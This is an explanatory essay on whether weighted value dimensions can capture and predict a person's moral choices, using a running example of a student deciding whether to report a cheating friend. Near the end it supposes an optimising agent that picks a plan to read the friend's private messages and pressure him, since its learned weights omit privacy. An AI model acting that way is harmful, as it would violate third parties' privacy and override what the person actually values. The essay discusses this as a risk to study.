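An agent that learned a student's weights from questions about cheating may have to advise on a dispute at work or in the family. To test whether the weights carry over, the evaluator fits them on one kind of case and predicts the person's answers on another. The function passes if its accuracy falls little and it still predicts the new cases better than the group average does. If it gets eight of ten right in familiar cases and six of ten in new ones, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 19 percentage points to a loss of 52, so one person's answers will rarely be enough to show whether the function passes.

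*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies a hard form of transfer, from a general questionnaire to particular situations. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then chose realistic questions that they thought revealed their culture's values. For each question, they picked and ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. A language model matched each value they named to one of Schwartz's ten.

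The researchers tested whether a person's questionnaire answers could predict which of two values they would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from the answers of people with very different profiles were even less accurate, so the general profile contained a little information about the person.

Priorities also changed with the topic. On average across the four cultures, conformity made up a larger share of people's priorities than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 compared with 0.15). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction made up a much larger share than conformity (0.36 compared with 0.12).

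These results don't show that people's weights change from topic to topic. How much a value matters in a situation depends on its weight and on how much the options differ on it. If reporting a friend gains one point of fairness and loses five points of loyalty, the fairness-first candidate gives 2 × 1 = 2 in favour of reporting and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 against. Loyalty matters more in this case, although the weight on fairness is four times as large. Mistakes in matching values to Schwartz's list would also push the result towards 50%. A better test of constant weights would score the options in each situation and predict the person's choice between them.

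The study still gives a good reason to ask about particular situations. In 95% of cases, a language model judged that a person's written answer fitted the priorities they had stated for the same question. The share fell to 84% when the researchers swapped the top two values. Stated priorities were also most alike among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic. This suggests some transfer within a topic, but the study compared groups of people and didn't follow individuals from one question to the next. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* takes the stricter position that a system for one context should learn from human decisions made in that context.

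### From answers to actions

Transfer is harder still when the new case is something the person does. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reports that earlier studies found correlations of at most 0.2 to 0.3 between general moral values and specific moral behaviour. At a correlation of 0.3, if two people differ on both, the one with the higher value score also shows more of the behaviour about 60% of the time.

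They then ran three studies in the Netherlands. The table gives some of the standardised effects, meaning how many standard deviations the behaviour changes when the value score rises by one standard deviation.

| Behaviour | Value | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care | Care and fairness in general | 2,320 | 0.03, not significant |
| Keeping distance during COVID-19 | Fairness in general | 1,396 | 0.15 |
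| Eating meat replacements | Care and fairness in general | 2,379 | 0.07 |
| Eating meat replacements | Care and fairness towards animals | 2,379 | 0.23 |

The largest effect of general values was 0.15. Adding general values to age, gender and education explained at most another 2.7% of the variation in behaviour. Values specific to animals predicted eating meat replacements better than general values did, and once the researchers included them, the general values no longer had a significant effect. But even the specific values barely predicted how often people ate chicken (−0.07).

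The studies probably understate the connection somewhat, because they used short versions of the questionnaires and some of the scales were unreliable. People also reported their own behaviour, and hours of informal care depend heavily on whether a relative needs it. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, write that a general value should show up in a pattern of behaviour over time, whereas a single act depends on whether the situation brings that value to mind. They cite earlier work in which stimulation, tradition and hedonism were more closely related to behaviour than benevolence (the value behind standing by a friend), security, achievement and conformity were.

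van den Berg and colleagues describe four stages at which a value can fail to affect behaviour. A student who cares about fairness may not realise that the friend's cheating hurt anyone, or may decide that loyalty matters more here. The student may judge that reporting is right but not intend to do it, because other friends would disapprove. Or they may intend to report the friend and never get round to it. A weighted sum represents only the second stage, the judgment.

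An agent that is meant to do what the person would endorse therefore shouldn't fail the test just because the student never filed a report. The evaluator should record what the student did and, separately, what they later think they should have done. If the function predicts the later judgment but not the action, it has learned what the student endorses but not what kept them from doing it. If it predicts neither, answers about imagined cases were a poor guide to real ones. Real dilemmas are rare, so collecting ten from one person could take years, and the result would be as uncertain as any other test with ten answers.

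### Showing the person their weights

Asking people whether their weights look right is a weak test, because people may prefer one summary to another even when it predicts no better, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found. A blind comparison is a stronger test. The evaluator shows the person two unlabelled descriptions, one based on their weights and one on another person's, and asks which fits them.

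The descriptions should say what the person would do, because few people know what a weight of 2 means. The description for the fairness-first candidate might read, "You would usually report a friend who cheated, even if it meant handing over their private messages." The loyalty-first description might read, "You would usually keep quiet about a friend who cheated, unless someone else had lost a great deal." The evaluator can prepare ten such pairs, each about a different trade-off. If the person picks the right description in nine of the ten pairs, that would be good evidence that they recognise their own weights, although the same wide intervals apply as for predictions.

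If the person often picks the stranger's description, either the weights are wrong or the person understands the dimensions differently from the agent. To find out which, the evaluator can show them the scores for a few cases. If they dispute the +1 on fairness for reporting the friend, the agent needs a different grounding for that dimension. If they accept the scores but reject the trade-off, the weights need to change. After any correction, the evaluator should test the function again on fresh answers, because a correction that pleases the person may still make the predictions worse.

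## Judging whether weighted dimensions capture what a person values

A function can pass every test of its predictions and still misdescribe the person. Defenders of the weighted sum can argue that its list of values is short, that people recognise the values on it, that the sum predicts much of what anyone could predict, and that people can correct it. These arguments don't require people to have numerical weights in their heads.

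On the Moral Machine data, a sum with 22 parameters came within 1.2 percentage points of a neural network. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's corrections to statements about their values improved predictions of their moral choices. Nobody can correct a network with 3,000 parameters in this way. A written profile of someone's values is as easy to correct, but it doesn't show how much of one value they would give up for another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer. But it grants that these functions are useful partly because they are compact, and that any practical replacement should be compact too.

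### Values that do not simply add

In a weighted sum, a point of loyalty counts for the same amount whatever else is true of the case. The philosopher G. E. Moore warned against this assumption in 1903. He believed in "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team whose mediocre players coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

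Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticises contrast arguments, a common kind of moral argument that compares two cases differing in only one respect. In the best-known example, from James Rachels, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. A second man plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objects that such arguments work only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the total. If factors can multiply or cancel one another, the difference between killing and letting die could have no moral effect in this case and a large one in others.

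An agent that fits a single set of weights makes the same kind of inference. For example, a person might give fairness a weight of 1 and loyalty a weight of 2, but feel no loyalty to a friend who has lied to them. When a friend has cheated but is honest with them about it, reporting has an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1, and they report 27% of the time. When the friend has lied to them, the advantage is 1, and they report 73% of the time. An agent that asks about both cases equally often without distinguishing them will conclude that fairness and loyalty matter equally to this person, and will predict a 50% chance of reporting every time.

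A feature may even count for an act in one case and against it in another. Someone's pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, for example, but a bully's pleasure in humiliating someone makes the bullying worse. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argues that reasons in general work this way and that morality therefore doesn't rest on general principles, a position called moral particularism. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a milder case from Derek Parfit, who called inequality a bad feature but said it doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist. Taken at face value, this gives inequality a negative weight in most cases and zero weight in that one.

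Many apparent reversals are changes in the score and don't require a change in the weight. If the friend has begged the student to report him because he can't face doing it himself, loyalty counts in favour of reporting, so the scorer should give reporting +1 on loyalty instead of −1. It can do this only if the case description mentions the request, so the agent needs fuller descriptions as well as a better scorer.

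For the remaining cases, the designer can add terms to the sum. A separate weight for loyalty to friends who have lied would fix the example above. But adding weights means asking more questions. Five dimensions can interact in ten pairs, which makes 15 weights instead of five. By the rough rule given earlier, the agent would need about 300 random answers instead of 100 for the same accuracy. If only six of the 15 weights differ from zero, the result of Yao and colleagues replaces the factor 15 with 6 × log(15/6), or about 5.5, and the agent can skip most of the extra questions. The agent can also look for common interactions in other people's answers first, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

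If the strongest form of particularism is true, no fixed set of extra terms will be enough to capture what a person values. Weighted sums still predict new answers fairly well when the dilemmas are similar. A particularist can accept this, because a feature may count the same way across a narrow range of cases, but would expect the weights to predict poorly outside that range.

### Values about a whole pattern of decisions

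Some values concern how decisions relate to each other. A student who wants the agent to treat friends and strangers alike can't say what this value implies for a friend who cheated without knowing how the agent treats strangers who cheat.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person's values mathematically as several weighted priorities. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, which specify what an agent does in every case it might meet. A priority is perfectly separable if it favours an option equally strongly whatever the rule does in other cases. It is inseparable if it favours one option under some rules and the other option under different rules. It is perfectly inseparable if these two groups of rules are equally large and its preference is equally strong in each.

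They prove that the logistic choice model and its close relatives cover exactly the special case in which all priorities are perfectly separable and the person is never undecided. Equal treatment can fall outside that case. Give it a value of 1 if the agent does the same about friends and strangers, and 0 otherwise:

| What the agent does about strangers | Value if it reports the friend | Value if it stays silent | Difference |
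|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the student considers both rows and gives them equal importance, the differences cancel, and the student's answer about the friend is the same whether equal treatment matters to them a great deal or not at all. Flanigan and Si prove this for any perfectly inseparable priority. Removing such a priority changes at most how consistent the person appears to be, so no number of single comparisons can reveal its weight.

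The omission can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the loyalty-first candidate also gives equal treatment a weight of 3. Reporting a stranger still scores +1 on fairness and 0 on loyalty.

| Rule | Fairness and loyalty | Equal treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nobody | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Report everybody | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Report only strangers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Report only friends | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

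An agent that has correctly learned the fairness and loyalty weights from single cases will report only strangers, although the student would much rather it reported nobody.

In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a rule determines who gets two goods, which are given out one at a time to either a relative or someone else. The person puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on family. Equality is perfectly inseparable here, so the agent learns only the family priority and gives both goods to the relative. That rule has a total value of 0.10, while giving one good to each would have had a value of 0.95.

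Other inseparable priorities affect the answers in a misleading way. Suppose someone wants 60% of grants to go to group A and 40% to group B, and judges a rule by the squared distance of each group's share from its target. There are two grants to give. If the other grant goes to B, giving this one to A reduces the total squared distance by 0.70. If the other goes to A, giving this one to B reduces it by 0.30. Someone who averages over the two possibilities favours A by 0.20, and they answer the same way about the second grant. The agent then gives both grants to A, even though the person wanted B to get 40%.

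These results depend on how people think about the cases a question leaves out. Flanigan and Si assume that a person considers all the possible rules and treats them symmetrically. A real student may assume that the agent reports strangers, and then say "report" about the friend so that both are treated equally. The answer would be informative in principle, but an agent whose only value dimensions are fairness and loyalty would take it as evidence of a concern for fairness.

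Asking about rules directly helps reveal a concern for equal treatment. If the agent asks the student in the table whether it should report nobody or only strangers, reporting nobody has an advantage of 2.5, so the student chooses it 92% of the time. A student with the same weights on fairness and loyalty but no concern for equal treatment would choose it 38% of the time. An agent can mostly ignore this problem when it makes a single decision for someone, but not when it sorts a person's applications or divides their donations.

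### What forced choices hide

The even candidate is torn about whether to report the friend who cheated, because fairness gives 1.25 in favour of reporting and loyalty gives 1.25 against it. When choosing between two identical forms, the same person has no reason to favour either one. The logistic choice model gives a 50% chance in both cases. Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes them by measuring the reasons for and against separately. A person is indifferent if the two amounts add up to less than some threshold, and in conflict if the total is large enough but the difference between the amounts is too small a share of it.

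They used simulations to test what happens when such people have to choose. In each case, the agent had to pick one of five candidates, each described by five features. The researchers drew 40 sets of true weights at random, and the agent chose its questions by Bayesian disagreement. Whenever a simulated person was torn or indifferent, they settled the matter in one of three ways:

| How the person chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
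|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important value that decided the case | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. On average, the agent's choices were nearly as good as possible, but it made serious mistakes in a few cases. Its weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Forced choices would therefore do little harm in a film recommender, but they are riskier when a single bad decision matters or when someone wants to interpret the weights.

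In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided, and the agent learned from this. With moderate thresholds, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and answered exactly as the logistic model assumes, and 0.34 when the agent threw away the undecided answers. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. Forced choices did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

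An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the two sides are close, but how informative depends on how consistently people answer. Suppose the three candidates are torn whenever the difference between the two sides is less than 40% of their total. Under Flanigan and Si's formula, letting them say so raises the expected information from the question about the friend from 0.21 to about 0.25 bits. If their weights were four times as large, which would make them about as consistent as the simulated people, the expected information would rise from 0.65 to 1.13 bits. Real people's answers to hard moral questions are probably closer to the first case.

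Flanigan and Si also caution that real people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit of allowing this answer may be smaller if the agent doesn't choose its questions. Allowing it is still worthwhile, because an agent shouldn't treat an arbitrary choice as a considered judgment.

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning to address both problems. The agent first asks the person to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and turns each statement into a function that ranks rules. It then asks for comparisons and the reasons behind them, adds any new priorities that come up, and reinterprets the earlier answers. Translating statements into functions is the weak point, because "treat people alike" could mean several things. Flanigan and Si suggest that the agent keep more than one version of the function and ask again when the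 difference would affect a decision. If priorities were perfectly inseparable, the agent would still have to ask about whole rules. They have not yet tried the method with people.

### How people explain their decisions

People may also decide in some way other than weighing and adding. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients three times while thinking aloud. The first pair was tailored to each participant. The other two came from the earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers. Participants in the new study also split over these two pairs, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

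The interviews revealed several ways of deciding:

| Strategy | Example | Can a weighted sum represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One child and two children count the same | Yes, with a different score |
| Ignoring small differences | Two years on the waiting list is too little to matter | Only partly |
| One deciding feature | The patient who gains more years of life | Often |
| Points | Three advantages against two, with more for important ones | Yes |
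| Importance that depends on the case | Waiting time counts more when the patients are otherwise similar | Only with extra terms |

In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. In difficult cases, eight named a single deciding feature and four gave the patients points. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. The researchers conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, because people don't treat features as independent and don't simply add them up.

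When the researchers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, most said that weighting each feature and adding or comparing the weights best matched their own approach. If-then rules came second. Participants could say that one feature mattered more than another, but not by how much. These self-reports are only weak evidence of how participants really decide, because some confused their own method with the one they would recommend as a policy.

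An agent that only has to predict choices can use a weighted model even if the person decides in a different way, as long as both lead to the same choices. If three features are each either present or absent, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the choices of someone who always follows the most important feature that differs between the options, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. The scores can also include thresholds, for example by recording whether someone has children instead of how many. Because people use different thresholds, the grounding then has to be partly personal.

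Ignoring small differences is harder to imitate. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

This person picks B over A and C over B because the years are close in both pairs, but picks A over C because those two are eight years apart. No set of weights can produce this circle of choices, because a personal value function gives each patient a single total. The agent can show the person all three choices and ask which one they would give up. If they withdraw one, the circle was a side effect of a shortcut. If they keep all three, the weighted sum does not capture what they value.

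Imprecise weights are less of a problem, because the agent's job is to estimate the numbers. A ranking is also a good start. Knowing the exact order of five weights gives up to 6.9 bits of information, about as much as seven perfect choices. But in the study by Handa and colleagues, rankings were poor predictors of which news articles people chose.

The kidney interviews covered 20 people and three comparisons each, and the researchers had chosen hard cases. The interviews show that people's reasoning varies, but not how often a weighted sum would wrongly predict which patient a person would choose. Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that a choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews.

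### Options that people cannot rank

In some hard choices, neither option may be better, yet the two may not be equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people had them. A weighted sum cannot represent such a gap, because given any two totals, either one is higher or they are equal.

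The philosopher Ruth Chang has examined a way to test whether two options are equal when a person can't choose between them, by improving one slightly. If the options were equal, the improved one would now be better. If the person still can't choose, the options weren't equal. Chang argues that such options can be "on a par" rather than incomparable. Parity is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and she argues that a person can still choose rationally between options on a par.

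One way to represent a gap is to give each weight a range instead of a single number. Suppose a student's weights on fairness and loyalty both run from 1 to 2. Reporting the friend is better only if its advantage is positive for every combination in those ranges:

| Case | Fairness and loyalty scores | Advantage of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A friend cheated | +1, −1 | −1 to +1 |
| The same, slightly more unfair | +1.2, −1 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
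| The cheating cost someone a scholarship | +3, −1 | +1 to +5 |

The student can't rank the options in the first case, and still can't after the small change in the second, but in the third they should clearly report the friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention interval-valued utilities of this kind as one of several alternatives to a single total. To use ranges, the agent has to ask extra questions, because it must find both ends of the range for each weight.

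These ranges differ from the agent's own uncertainty. The agent's posterior narrows as answers come in, but a student who can't rank two options may still be unable to after a hundred questions. An agent that forces a choice every time can't tell its own uncertainty from the student's inability to rank. If it lets the student decline to choose, and the student keeps declining as the agent improves one option in steps, the agent has good evidence of a gap in the student's ranking.

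### Values too intricate for a short list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that human values have no short description and that leaving out even one could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he gives the example of a powerful agent that has learned every human value except the desire for variety. It might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever.

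Part of the reply is the earlier point that a person can have few weights even if the grounding behind them takes a long description. This doesn't cover values missing from the list, and leaving a value out does more harm the more freely the agent can search for options. Suppose one plan in 10,000 does very well on fairness and loyalty but badly on an unlisted value such as privacy. One such plan might be to read the friend's private messages and use them to pressure him into confessing. If this plan scores +3 on fairness, 0 on loyalty and −10 on privacy, the fairness-first candidate's listed weights give it an advantage of 6 over silence. With a privacy weight of 1, the true advantage is −4. An agent that compares two ordinary options will almost never encounter such a plan, but one that searches through 50,000 plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one and will choose it because of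 its high score.

Yudkowsky's argument is about agents with enormous power. It gives little reason to avoid using a short list of dimensions to choose between options that people have written, but it is a reason not to use the same list as the goal of an open-ended search.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a complete and accurate list might not be what an agent should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the widespread assumption that aligning an AI system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences. They point out that a preference only ranks one option above another, whereas concepts such as "honest" and "helpful" both describe and evaluate an act, and explain why someone prefers it. Without those reasons, an agent is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

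Named value dimensions partly answer the criticism that choices alone leave out a person's reasons, since they record both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of treating values as features in a sum, but object that this makes evaluation look too simple. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. They add that even when people do trade one value against another, a utility function doesn't give their reasons for doing so.

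In their own model of human decisions, a person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then combines the values as far as possible, and then decides. These three stages correspond to the grounding, the weights and the choice model. The main difference is in the second stage, where their result can depend on the context, may come with a justification and may leave some options unranked. A weighted sum is the simplest version of that stage, and adding ranges or extra terms brings it closer to theirs.

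Even a perfect model of the person would face another objection. Suppose the loyalty-first candidate wants the agent to tell the exam board that the friend was somewhere else. The agent shouldn't lie to the board, even if it has learned this student's values correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on these standards. The personal weights would then guide the agent only within those standards.

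*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences exist at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that people partly construct them through interaction. If we measure success only by how well an agent satisfies the preferences a person expresses, we can't distinguish an agent that respects the person's choices from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. The weights also don't determine which level of preference should take precedence. For example, a student may give loyalty a high weight whenever a friend is in trouble and still want to become someone who puts fairness first.

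### Predicting, advising and acting unsupervised

These objections are more or less serious depending on what the agent does with the weights. To predict answers, it needs only a function that works on the kind of case it will meet, even if that function gets the person's reasoning wrong. A mistake does little harm if it only leads to a poor guess about what the person will say. For the even candidate, a predicted 50% chance of reporting the friend is correct.

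The same figure is of little use as advice. When a candidate's figure is even, an adviser should tell the student that fairness and loyalty both matter a great deal here and point in opposite directions. That requires accurate weights and a way to distinguish conflict from indifference. The weights don't have to be complete, because the student hears the reasons and can point out what the agent has forgotten.

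An agent that acts unsupervised doesn't have this protection. It has to do something about the friend even if the student can't rank the options, and nobody checks whether a value is missing or whether the agent's decisions form a pattern the student would object to. Most people in the kidney interviews seem to have seen this difference. Keswani and colleagues report that 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, and many asked for human oversight. One participant, however, liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer to avoid feeling guilty about the result.

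Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider learned reward functions suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Within such a task, an agent could reasonably act alone if its choice is best under every plausible set of weights, it has asked the person about similar options, the person has approved the general rule it follows, and someone can undo the result. Choosing which of a student's study groups to put in the calendar could meet all four conditions after the student has answered twenty questions. Reporting a friend to the exam board cannot be undone, so the agent should leave that decision to the student even if it is certain of the weights.
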